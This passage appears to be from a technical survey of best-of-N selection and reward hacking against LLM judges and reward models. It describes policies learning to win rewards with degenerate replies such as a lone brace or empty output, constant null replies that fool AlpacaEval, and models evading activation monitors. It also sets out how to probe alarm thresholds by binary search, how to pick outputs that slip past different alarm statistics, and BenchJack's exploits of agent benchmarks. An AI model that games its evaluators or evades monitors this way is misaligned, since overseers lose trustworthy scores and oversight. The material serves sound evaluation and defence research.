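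The best number of attempts can be much higher when mistakes do little harm, and it is zero when they are harmful enough. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of wrong programs rose only gradually with the number of attempts, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let p be the probability that an attempt is correct, τ the probability that the evaluator accepts a correct attempt, and f its false-acceptance rate. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the user submits a random accepted attempt out of N, the probability of submitting a correct one is

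(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the probability of success can't exceed a/s, the share of accepted attempts that are correct. With the same evaluator (τ = 1 and f = 0.5%), this ceiling is 98% for a task the model solves 20% of the time, 67% for one it solves 1% of the time, and 17% for one it solves 0.1% of the time. Wrongly accepted attempts have little effect when N is small, because they lower the probability of success by at most N·f compared with an evaluator that never accepts a wrong attempt. For ten attempts at f = 0.5%, the loss is at most 5 percentage points.

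Iyengar also shows how misleading a single average success rate can be. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. An acceptance is most likely to be spurious on those 44 problems.

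On three programming benchmarks, Iyengar found that evaluators accept a larger share of wrong programs from more capable models. This is compatible with the result that weaker models' passing programs are wrong more often. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 5% of its wrong programs. Suppose a strong model is right 80% of the time and the tests accept 20% of its wrong programs. Then 69% of the weak model's passing programs are correct, compared with 95% of the strong model's.

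### Asking the judge again

Taking the majority of several verdicts on each output removes random errors but reinforces shared ones. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were marked correct by at least six of eight LLM judges.

Taking a majority vote of k verdicts instead of a single verdict lowers the ceiling a/s if it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by more than that of correct ones. Suppose each verdict has a 60% chance of accepting a wrong answer and a 90% chance of accepting a correct one. A majority of five accepts 68% of wrong answers and 99% of correct ones. These rates are 1.14 and 1.10 times the single-verdict rates, so the vote makes an accepted answer slightly less likely to be correct. If the rate for correct answers had started at 80%, it would have grown by a factor of 1.18 and the vote would have helped. With real judges, voting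 lowered the ceiling on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

### Which part of the ranking best-of-N uses

With graded scores, best-of-N submits the top scorer instead of a random accepted output. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case by ranking the outputs a model could give to one prompt. An output has quantile u if it scores higher than a share u of them. Q(u) is the average true quality of outputs at that quantile, such as the probability that they are correct.

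An output at quantile u wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N outputs could be the winner, so its quantile has density N·u^(N−1), and the expected quality of the selected output is

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, over u from 0 to 1

V(N) is a weighted average of Q, and increasing N only shifts the weight toward the highest-scoring outputs. The top 1% of outputs have a total weight of 1 − 0.99^N, which is 47% for N = 64.

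Degenerate outputs could easily occupy the top 1% of evaluator scores. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs consist of a single colon, and the evaluator gives them its highest score. Suppose also that it ranks all other outputs well, so that an output at score quantile u is correct with probability u.

| N | Weight above the 99th percentile | Selected output is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 49% |
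| 10 | 10% | 81% |
| 64 | 47% | 51% |
| 256 | 92% | 8% |

Choosing the output with the highest evaluator score works very well up to N = 10. At N = 64 it is hardly better than choosing at random, and at N = 256 it nearly always picks a colon.

The gain from one more output has a similar formula:

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N · (1 − u) dQ(u)

An additional output changes the result only if it scores higher than the current top output, and the result then changes by the difference in Q between their two quantiles. The factor u^N(1 − u) is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so the effect of the next output depends mostly on how Q changes near the top 1/N of the ranking. If Q never falls as u increases, V never falls as N grows. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V either does the same or falls from the start, and the best N is the first at which another output does not increase V.

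The quantile formula for V(N) is older than this paper. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) used it in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* to argue that V has at most one turning point, whatever the true quality looks like. That claim is too strong. If the only good outputs are those between the 50th and 80th percentiles and those in the top 0.1%, V rises from 30% at N = 1 to 39% at N = 2, falls to 3% at N = 20, and rises again to 63% at N = 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove the weaker statement that V has no more turning points than Q.

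### Gaussian, Laplace and heavy-tailed errors

Whether Q falls near the top depends on the evaluator's errors. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an error, S = R + ε, where quality is bounded and the error is independent of it. A very high score can then come from high quality or a large error. If a good output has R = 1 and a bad one has R = 0, the good output needs an error of s − 1 to score s, and the bad one needs an error of s. How strongly the score indicates a good output depends on how much rarer the larger error is.

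The next table gives the probability that an output with a given score is good, assuming half of all outputs are good. The Gaussian and Laplace errors have standard deviation 1. The density of the heavy-tailed errors falls as the inverse fourth power of their size.

| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 80% | 84% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 80% | 71% |
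| 10 | over 99.9% | 80% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 80% | 51% |

With Gaussian errors, an error of 5 is 90 times rarer than one of 4, and the ratio keeps growing as errors get larger, so higher scores are increasingly strong evidence of quality. With Laplace errors, the ratio is always 4.1, and the evidence stops getting stronger. With heavy-tailed errors, the ratio approaches 1. An error of 100 is almost as common as one of 99, so an extreme score provides almost no information about quality. Gui and colleagues prove that, as N grows, the quality of the best-of-N output approaches the highest possible quality in the Gaussian case, a plateau above the average in the Laplace case, and the average in the heavy-tailed case.

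Their simulations followed this pattern for N up to 512. Quality clearly declined after an early peak in all 24 settings with heavy-tailed errors (Student-distributed with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom), but in none of the Gaussian or Laplace settings. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the average.

A more accurate evaluator delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak only from N = 12 to N = 32, and the loss by N = 512 fell from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true quality.

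### When bad outputs have the most variable scores

The reassuring result for Gaussian errors holds only if the errors vary equally for good and bad outputs. Suppose good outputs score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, while bad outputs score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5. With equal numbers of each, an output that scores between about 0.1 and 3.5 is more likely to be good, but one above 3.5 is more likely to be bad. Gui and colleagues prove that the quality of the selected output then approaches the level with the largest error variance, even if that is the worst level. In one simulation of this kind, best-of-512 did worse than a random choice. In another case where selection failed, the evaluator still ranked the better of two outputs first 83% of the time.

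Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe the same problem as a contest between two maxima, the highest score among the correct outputs and the highest among the incorrect ones. At small N, the group with the higher average usually wins. At large N, the group with the heavier upper tail does. For Gaussian scores with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, where the incorrect group w has the lower mean and the larger spread, the two maxima are about level at

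n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

In the example above, n* is about 7. If the bad outputs had a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 1.5, n* would be about 3,000. The formula is only a rough guide because it leaves out how common each group is, but it shows that a small misjudgement of the spread can change the safe N by a factor of several hundred.

The highest score can also come from a bad group that is rare. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) gives a toy example in which a small class of unsafe outputs slips past a safety filter and has a heavier score tail than the safe outputs. The unsafe share of selected outputs rises from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192. If the system instead chooses at random among the outputs that pass the filter, the unsafe share stays near 2.3%, so the increase must come from taking the maximum.

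Degenerate outputs may well have unusually variable scores, since they are rare in evaluators' training data. A possible example is the Qwen judge that usually accepted an opening brace but almost always rejected the other strings. But nobody seems to have measured the error variance of degenerate outputs directly.

### Tail excess

To find out whether an evaluator has this problem, one can check the quality of the outputs it ranks highest. Gui and colleagues define the *tail excess* above quantile τ (here a cut-off, not an acceptance rate) as

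T_τ = (1/(1 − τ)) · ∫ (Q(u) − μ) du, over u from τ to 1

where μ is the average quality of all outputs. In words, it is the average quality of the top-ranked outputs minus the average quality of all of them. If it is negative, the top scorers are worse than a random choice. Tail excess depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't change if someone rescales the scores.

The width of the top band should match the intended N. In the example with the colons, the tail excess is −0.49 for the top 1% but +0.37 for the top 12.5%. Someone planning to use N = 64 would miss the problem if they looked only at the wider band.

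The first test on real models used 256 answers by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 500 problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 from GSM8K. Four reward models scored the answers, once with the question and once without. Accuracy declined by a statistically clear amount in only one of the 16 combinations. When the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored MATH-500 answers without the question, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6.0 percentage points lower at N = 256. The tail excess of the top 1% was −0.031, compared with +0.054 with the question included.

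In the failing case, the top-ranked answers were shorter than the rest and less likely to contain a final answer that a program could extract. This is the closest these experiments come to degenerate outputs. The missing question may not have caused the failure, because there was no clear decline when the researchers kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with a placeholder. The failure may instead have come from submitting the answer as if it were the user's message.

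The second test used public data with 32 responses per prompt from four models, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and code. These five tasks and 13 reward models gave 65 combinations. For each, Gui and colleagues compared the top four responses with all 32. The tail excess was negative in six combinations, all on the programming benchmark MBPP+. Only one of the six, with the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, had a statistically clear rise and fall, peaking at N = 2 and losing 5.9 points by N = 32. In three others, selection did clear harm from the second response on, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points.

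The wrong programs at the top of these rankings were not degenerate. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and slightly more likely to be valid code with a documented function. The result depended on which model wrote the programs. For the reward model Eurus, the tail excess was +0.130 on programs by Llama-3-8B and −0.127 on those by Claude 3 Haiku, so a reward model that is safe on one model's programs can fail on another's.

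Tail excess can also be used to limit N. The researchers measured it on half of the prompts, chose a smaller N if it was negative, and tested that choice on the other half. Limiting N clearly helped in 9 of 130 such trials. Tail excess predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.983, but ordinary rank accuracy, the share of pairs in which the correct response scores higher, did about as well at 0.972. In the six bad combinations, rank accuracy was only 39% to 54%, enough to show that these reward models were poor without examining the tail. Tail excess should have an advantage when an evaluator ranks nearly everything well and fails only at the very top, as in the colon example, but the public data contain no clear case of this.

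### Why the scores alone are not enough

Without outside information about quality, no statistic of the scores can show whether the highest-scoring output is good or spurious. If every good output were relabelled as bad and every bad one as good, all the scores would stay the same, including the maximum, but a top-scoring output that had been good would now be bad. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an output with score s is good are the overall odds multiplied by g(s)/b(s), where g and b are the score densities of good and bad outputs. Unlabelled scores can be used to estimate only the mixture of g and b, which does not determine this ratio.

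In the public data, the spread of the highest scores predicted the need for a cap with an AUROC of 0.355, which is worse than guessing. Methods that work without labels therefore have to make assumptions about what the labels would show. Yano and colleagues fit two Gaussians to the scores, treat the one with the higher mean as the correct outputs, and stop sampling near n*. If colons form the higher cluster, this rule will treat them as correct. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) selects aggressively when the scores have a light upper tail and cautiously when the tail is heavy. This would be a sensible precaution against heavy-tailed errors, but a heavy tail can also come from a few excellent outputs, and a colon with a constant score doesn't add a heavy tail.

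Labels solve the problem if they cover the top of the ranking. With K labelled outputs for a prompt, we can estimate V(N) for every N up to K by using the weights of the estimator U from earlier and replacing each score with the output's true quality. If c_(j) is the quality of the output with the jth-lowest score, the estimate is

Σ c_(j) · C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N), summed from j = N to K

A simpler check is to run best-of-N on several prompts and read the winners. If a fifth of winners are spurious, a sample of 21 has a 99% chance of including at least one. The reader doesn't have to be an expert to recognize degenerate outputs.

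Neither check covers a larger N. Gui and colleagues prove that however well selection works up to N = K, a fault in a small enough share of outputs could still ruin it at a larger N. At the rate of degenerate replies that Lyu and colleagues measured in an ordinary model, 0.7% of sets of 64 outputs would contain one, compared with 67% of sets of 10,000. If the evaluator gives such replies its top score, a test at N = 64 would almost certainly miss the problem.

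### Soft selection

*Soft best-of-N* draws the output at random from the N candidates, with probabilities proportional to e^(λS), where S is the score. A λ of zero gives a uniform choice, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. In the colon example, with the quantile as the score and λ = 10, the selected output is correct about 80% of the time for large N. This accuracy is close to the 81% that ordinary selection reaches at its best N, and it doesn't collapse as N grows.

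Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt after reversing the relation between score and quality at the top of the ranking. With only the top 5% reversed, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% higher quality than ordinary selection from N = 50 on. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Tuned soft selection reached peak quality and stayed there in cases where quality under ordinary selection rose and then declined. The best λ was zero when the small model's scores were misleading throughout.

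They also propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws the number of candidates at random and then takes the top scorer. Its advantage is having only one setting to tune. Their tuning method, HedgeTune, requires true quality scores for a sample of outputs, so soft selection still needs labels. Soft selection also isn't clearly better than a cap on N. On the six bad combinations in the public data, the cap and a soft method that Gui and colleagues tuned on the same labels both gained 9.2 points over best-of-32.

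Results from robotics are more modest. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot choose among up to 75 candidate movements. They scored the movements with a physics simulator into which they had introduced three kinds of error. Across all 60 tasks, best-of-75 still raised the share of episodes completed safely slightly, from 43.8% with no selection to 47.0%. With an error-free simulator, the share was 49.8%. But a larger N sharply lowered completion on some tasks, such as handing over a soda can, where it fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75.

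Soft selection raised safe completion by 4.3 and 4.4 points for two kinds of error and by 1.3 points for the third, and no single λ was best for all three. Khattar and colleagues also counted how often the robot chose a movement that the simulator predicted to be safe but that broke a safety rule. With one kind of error, the count rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. No filter that relies on the same simulator's predictions can catch these violations.

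### Penalties for unfamiliar outputs

Another approach is to lower the score of any output on which the evaluator is likely to be wrong. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this with a second network, which they train on typical responses to reproduce the reward model's internal activations. The network does this badly on unusual responses, so its error measures how unfamiliar a response is. The system then selects the output with the highest value of

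score − λ · (prediction error)

The table gives accuracy at N = 512 for responses by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The researchers trained the second network only on GSM8K problems.

| Benchmark | Score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three benchmarks. On the two harder ones, it worked best alone, and adding the reward model's score reduced accuracy. On GSM8K, the penalty prevented the decline at large N and also raised the highest accuracy at any N from 79.3% to 82.6%. Yu and colleagues report that an earlier method, which keeps the selected outputs statistically close to the model's usual ones, also prevented the decline but seldom beat ordinary selection at its best N.

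Larger versions of the second network reproduced the activations more closely but led to lower accuracy at N = 512 (78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for small versions), probably because they could also reproduce the activations for unusual responses.

None of these experiments included blank replies or lone colons. A penalty for unfamiliarity should work against a lone colon that the model almost never writes, but it would fail if such replies were common in the second network's training data. It could also reject a correct answer in an unusual format.

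A simple rule takes less work when the degenerate outputs are already known. In the colon example, deleting lone colons before selection raises the share of correct choices at N = 256 from 8% to 99%, with no change to the evaluator. But the rule doesn't remove other strings that the evaluator wrongly accepts, and selection is likely to find one when N is large.

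## What happens when an adversary or a trained policy chooses the outputs?

The formulas in the earlier sections treat outputs as random draws and describe the *sampled maximum*, the highest of n scores. Someone who wants to fool an evaluator cares about the *attainable maximum*, the highest score any output could get. The sampled maximum can be far lower, because sampling finds only outputs that the policy writes fairly often. If a million samples all score below some level, the rule of three implies that the policy writes higher-scoring outputs at most about three times in a million. Such outputs may still exist, and a search or a training run may find them.

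Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, measured this gap with "null models", which give the same reply to every request. Their main target was AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. They first had ChatGPT write dozens of persuasive replies that praised themselves without answering anything. These won less than 1% of comparisons. A constant reply that they found by search won 86.5%, while the best verified entry from a real model had won 57.5%. (These win rates include the benchmark's correction for length.)

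This judge would have passed an audit that used only the persuasive replies. Testing only strings that work on other judges can also miss a weakness. A hand-written reply with a 76.8% win rate under GPT-4 as the judge won 2.9% with Llama-3-8B and 0.4% with Llama-3-70B. A separate search against each Llama judge found replies that raised those rates to 95.4% and 95.1%.

### Estimating the ceiling from samples

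Forecasts of rare failures extrapolate the sampled maximum to a larger sample size n, but they still assume random draws. Extreme-value theory seems more useful when scores have a ceiling, because fitting a Weibull limit also estimates that ceiling.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried this on image classifiers, which can change their answer after a tiny change to the image. Suppose the classifier prefers the right class to another class by a margin g, and L is the steepest slope of that margin over all nearby images, which makes L an attainable maximum. Then no change smaller than g/L can reverse the preference. To estimate L, they drew 500 batches of 1,024 random nearby images, recorded the steepest slope in each batch, fitted a Weibull distribution to the 500 values and took its upper end. The estimate of g/L is called the *CLEVER*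 score.

If an attack succeeds with a smaller change than the CLEVER score, the score is too high. For two of three large networks, this happened on at most 4% of images. For the third, Inception-v3, the stronger of two attacks did this on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, although the score was usually only slightly too high.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample adds a staircase function that rounds each input to one of 255 levels before it reaches the network. The output then changes only in sudden jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Random samples therefore find a slope of zero, and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust, although it is as easy to fool as before. Replacing the jumps with very narrow ramps makes the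 function continuous, as the theory requires, but random samples will still almost always miss the ramps. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user can't tell a robust network from a failed estimate.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they had designed the score for developers who know how their own network works. Such a developer can ignore the rounding step when calculating slopes. With this correction, neither coarser colours nor JPEG compression raised the scores. This solves the problem only for known steps. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of ways to estimate such slopes, still presents CLEVER as the extreme-value approach.

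The same problem probably affects judges of text. The opening brace that fooled Qwen3.6-35B corresponds to a narrow ramp, and the scores of the other 13 strings in that audit did not reveal it.

Thresholds based on extreme-value theory have similar limits when someone attacks them. The classifier of Atienza and colleagues refuses to answer when an image is too far from its training data. They prove that, with high probability, it refuses any adversarial image that the attacker has changed by no more than a certain amount. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, and their tests used a standard attack on the classifier, not one that adapts to the detector.

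### What each statistic lets through

An adversary who knows which statistic an alarm uses can exploit what the statistic ignores. Suppose a run has 1,000 outputs, healthy anomaly scores are standard Gaussian, an output containing only a colon scores 10, and each alarm fires on 5% of healthy runs. The third column of the table assumes that the adversary writes all 1,000 outputs. The last column assumes that the adversary wants to cause a false alarm and can replace a few outputs in a healthy run.

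| Alarm | Fires when | Most colons that can pass | Planted colons for a 95% chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | the highest score is above 3.88 | 0 | 1 |
| 99th percentile | the 10th-highest score is above 2.55 | 9 | 8 |
| Mean | the mean is above 0.052 | 95 | 11 |

To pass a test on the maximum, an adversary must keep every output's score below the threshold. A test on the q-quantile ignores how high the top fraction 1 − q of scores are, so nine colons can pass the 99th-percentile alarm if the other 991 outputs score below 2.55. With the mean, the adversary can offset colons with outputs that look unusually healthy. If 905 outputs score −1, which is lower than about five-sixths of healthy scores, the other 95 can all be colons. The earlier power calculations didn't allow for this because they assumed that the outputs without a fault were ordinary.

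The maximum has a different weakness. An adversary could give all 1,000 outputs a score of 3.8 without triggering its alarm, although the mean would detect this. Both alarms together, each at 2.5%, would still miss a run in which 200 outputs score 4 and 800 score −1. A count of scores above 3 would detect those 200, since a healthy run has only one or two. Each added test forces the adversary to imitate the healthy distribution more closely.

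False alarms are easiest to cause with the maximum, since a single planted output is enough. A user can even cause one by accident, by asking the model to reply with only a colon, which it correctly does. An alarm that requires k outputs above its threshold can miss up to k − 1 degenerate outputs, and an adversary needs to plant at most k outputs to set it off. If a person reads the top-scoring output after each alarm, a false alarm wastes only a few seconds. If the alarm automatically stops a training run, or if frequent false alarms lead the staff to raise the threshold, a larger k may be worth the missed outputs.

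Planting an output in the calibration data has the opposite effect. Like accidental contamination, it can keep the alarm from firing.

*RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) is the one direct comparison with trained policies. In it, models trained to evade monitors of their internal activations could evade those that took the mean or median over tokens, but largely failed to evade those that took the maximum.

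No statistic helps if the degenerate output has an ordinary anomaly score. Zheng and colleagues tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among the reference model's answers, so that the filter would accept all of them. The filter also accepted the constant reply that had a 76.8% win rate.

### Learning the threshold by trial

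An adversary who doesn't know the threshold on the maximum score may be able to find it by binary search, if they can submit runs, see whether the alarm fires, and calculate the anomaly scores. Suppose the threshold is between 0 and 10. A run with one output that scores 5 and 999 that score very low shows whether the threshold is above or below 5. Each later run tests the middle of the remaining range, so ten runs are enough to locate the threshold to within 0.01.

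Changing the threshold at random between runs is only a partial defence. If it varies between 3.6 and 4.2, a score below 3.6 never triggers an alarm. Limiting the number of queries is more effective, as is reporting alarms late or only to people who don't control the outputs.

Adaptive queries also weaken the statistical corrections from earlier sections. For a fixed list of 20 strings, a Bonferroni correction divides the false-alarm rate by 20. In a search, each yes-or-no answer can determine what to try next, so 20 answers can lead to any of 2^20 final outputs, about a million. A correction valid for every possible search must allow for all of them. Few searches are efficient enough to need such a strict correction, but dividing by 20 may be too lenient.

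If the detector's verdict is part of the reward, training queries the detector thousands of times. In their reinforcement learning experiments, Lyu and colleagues kept their detectors out of the reward and used them only for monitoring. Even then, information can leak if a team repeatedly restarts training after an alarm and keeps the first run that doesn't set it off.

### Published and private probe sets

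Publishing a probe set lets developers train their evaluators to reject the outputs in it. This can make evaluators better, but it also makes the highest acceptance rate on that set a poor measure of what else they accept.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) illustrates both effects. The researchers trained a policy against an LLM judge on two sets of mathematics problems, with ten runs on each. Across the 20 runs, the judge wrongly accepted 13,190 of 160,000 outputs, including 11,594 empty ones. In one run, the policy wrote coherent solutions for the first 150 steps, then progressively shorter ones, and only empty replies by step 170. The researchers then retrained the judge to reject strings that a search had found. In new runs against the retrained judge, wrongly accepted empty replies fell to 74. Gupta and Joshi report that the retraining prevented all eight collapses, but that a new search found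 strings the retrained judges still accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

How much a list helps depends on how many of the policy's own exploits it covers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studied training with corrections for audited exploits. When the audit covered only a small share of the exploits the policy started with, the policy still often exploited the evaluator at the end of training.

Zheng and colleagues exploited a fault in the judge that didn't depend on particular questions or prompt wording, so keeping these secret gave little protection. They searched for their constant replies using public instructions, then tested them on AlpacaEval's. With the Llama-3-8B judge, this gave the 95.4% win rate mentioned above, compared with 99.8% when the search could use the test instructions themselves. A reply found using reworded versions of the judge's prompt had a 92.1% win rate under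 the original prompt.

A private probe set is still useful because developers can't train the evaluator to pass it. But it has to stay private after the first audit, and someone has to add new strings as policies change. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of evaluators for robots, notes that training moves a policy's outputs towards the region where its evaluator is wrong, so a one-time correction stops working after the next round of training. Gupta and Joshi give an example from language models, in which an evaluator that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

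*No Free Checker* recommends scoring the policy's outputs twice, once with the evaluator used in training and once with a panel of evaluators that were not. A policy that has learned only to satisfy its own evaluator should fail the second test. However, the panel needs different weaknesses from the training evaluator, and judges often make the same mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study found that the verdicts of nine leading judges were worth only about two independent verdicts.

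### Which fault a policy exploits first

A policy in training is less thorough than a deliberate search. It can learn to exploit a fault only if it already produces the right string from time to time and the evaluator rewards it. Lyu and colleagues combine these two conditions in a measure they call *exposure*:

exposure = (outputs per training step) × (share of outputs that show the pattern) × (share of those that the judge accepts)

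A pattern's exposure is the expected number of rewarded outputs with that pattern per step. In one run with 256 outputs per step, the policy first exploited a lone "{", which the starting policy wrote in 2.46% of outputs and the judge accepted 69% of the time, for an exposure of 4.3. The judge accepted "Thought process:" more often, 86% of the time, but the starting policy wrote it in only 0.66% of outputs, so its exposure was 1.5.

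The experiments used 14 patterns of degenerate reply, seven judges and a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. This policy rarely writes such replies by itself, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with degenerate strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so that every pattern was rare in one and common in another.

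Each run then trained the policy for 300 steps with one judge as the only source of reward. Four judges each had three runs on hard problems and three on easy ones, and the other three each had three runs on hard problems. Three more runs used a policy without the added strings, for a total of 36. A pattern counted as exploited if its share of accepted, wrong outputs rose by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

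Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. The table compares three ways to predict which pattern comes first, and includes two smaller experiments.

| Experiment | Runs with exploitation | Highest exposure correct | Highest false-acceptance rate correct | Most frequent pattern correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 main runs | 12 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 runs with only two added patterns | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 runs with one pattern blocked | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

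In five of the 12 main runs, the pattern that came first was neither the most frequent nor the most often accepted. The runs with two added patterns are a stronger test because the strings made up only 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples and Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training. They also chose each pair so that the prediction from exposure differed from one of the simpler predictions.

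In the last experiment, a rule rejected one pattern throughout training. When the rule rejected the pattern that had appeared first in the original run, exploitation started with a different pattern, only 10 or 20 steps later than in that run. Rejecting one known pattern may therefore delay exploitation very little.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the winning patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by then, and the number of steps they took to do so was roughly inversely proportional to their exposure. The fitted formula gives about 138 steps for an exposure of 2 and 68 steps for an exposure of 4. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 won in any run.

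More accurate judges were not always safer in training. One fine-tuned judge had an accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 93.3% for the original model. Policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the original in only one of three. The fine-tuned judge also accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

All of the exploitation occurred on hard problems. The training method, GRPO, draws eight replies to each problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If the judge accepts a share q of the replies, an accepted reply gets a weight of

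√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

The weight is about 1.9 on the hard problems, where q = 20%, and 0.7 on the easy ones, where q = 64%. An accepted brace therefore affected the policy much more when legitimate rewards were rare.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) supports this with faults that the researchers built into the evaluator. When the evaluator rewarded every wrong answer containing the word "python", training collapsed. When it rewarded 80% of them, the collapse was only partial. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the fault, probably because it could already solve most of the problems and had little to gain from a trick that worked half the time.

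### When a second pattern takes over

Exposure predicts which pattern the policy exploits first, but the policy may not stay with it. In six of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the policy later began to exploit a second pattern, which the judge accepted more often than the first.

In the brace example, about 22% of the policy's outputs earned a reward at the start, so both "{" and "Thought process:" did better than average. Once the policy was writing mostly braces, the average approached the brace's acceptance rate of 69%, and only a pattern with a higher rate, such as "Thought process:" at 86%, could still gain. The policy started exploiting "Thought process:" ten steps after the brace and had switched to it by the end of the run. The exposure of "Thought process:" before training had been below 1.92, too low for any pattern to come first.

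A takeover also requires that the policy still writes the second pattern occasionally. In one run, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate had already disappeared from the outputs, and the first pattern persisted.

An audit should report both the highest exposure and the highest false-acceptance rate. The highest exposure indicates which fault a policy is likely to exploit first. The highest false-acceptance rate is a poor guide to that, but it shows how much reward a policy could eventually earn if it finds the string with that rate.

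Measuring exposure requires sampling from the policy as well as testing the judge. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 outputs for each version of the policy and each set of problems. By the rule of three, a pattern that appears in none of them has an exposure of at most 0.19, so it is unlikely to come first within 300 steps.

### Added faults and natural ones

The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers added the degenerate strings themselves. In the unmodified policy, all 14 patterns together would have had an exposure below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted every one. The three runs without added strings showed no exploitation. If the fitted formula held for exposures that low, exploitation would take more than 10,000 steps to begin, but this is so far outside the tested range that the estimate is unreliable.

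The evidence also comes from only one policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three versions of that policy, so they are not 12 independent tests. Exploitation became more common as the share of added strings rose, but the trend fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). A larger policy might also find patterns that aren't among the 14, and no detector for known patterns would catch them.

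Exploitation does occur without added strings. Zhao and colleagues discovered the "Thought process:" fault that way, and the runs in *AdvJudge-Zero* that ended in empty replies are another example. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent trained with the benchmark's LLM-based verifier as its reward learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions, which led the verifier to accept them wrongly. Adding a check on the style of the actions stopped this. These outputs were long and elaborate, so a detector for short or repetitive replies would have missed them.

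### Auditing by search

A random sample can miss what a search would find, so an auditor can run the search first. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system that does this for agent benchmarks. BenchJack directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark assigns scores, look for eight common types of flaw, and build an exploit that gets the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The exploit may use only information and actions that a model would have in a normal evaluation.

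BenchJack achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a single task. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the scorer trusts test results from an environment that the submitted code can alter. BenchJack found 219 flaws in total, but this count is a poor measure of how exploitable a benchmark is. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task, and one that affects every task is enough for a perfect score, so the worst flaw is more informative than the average one.

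Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks, and almost all of the original exploits stopped working. An audit that only reran known exploits would have passed the repaired benchmarks. But when BenchJack searched again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable. The repairs failed mainly where the agent and the scorer shared an environment, a flaw that would require a redesign to fix.

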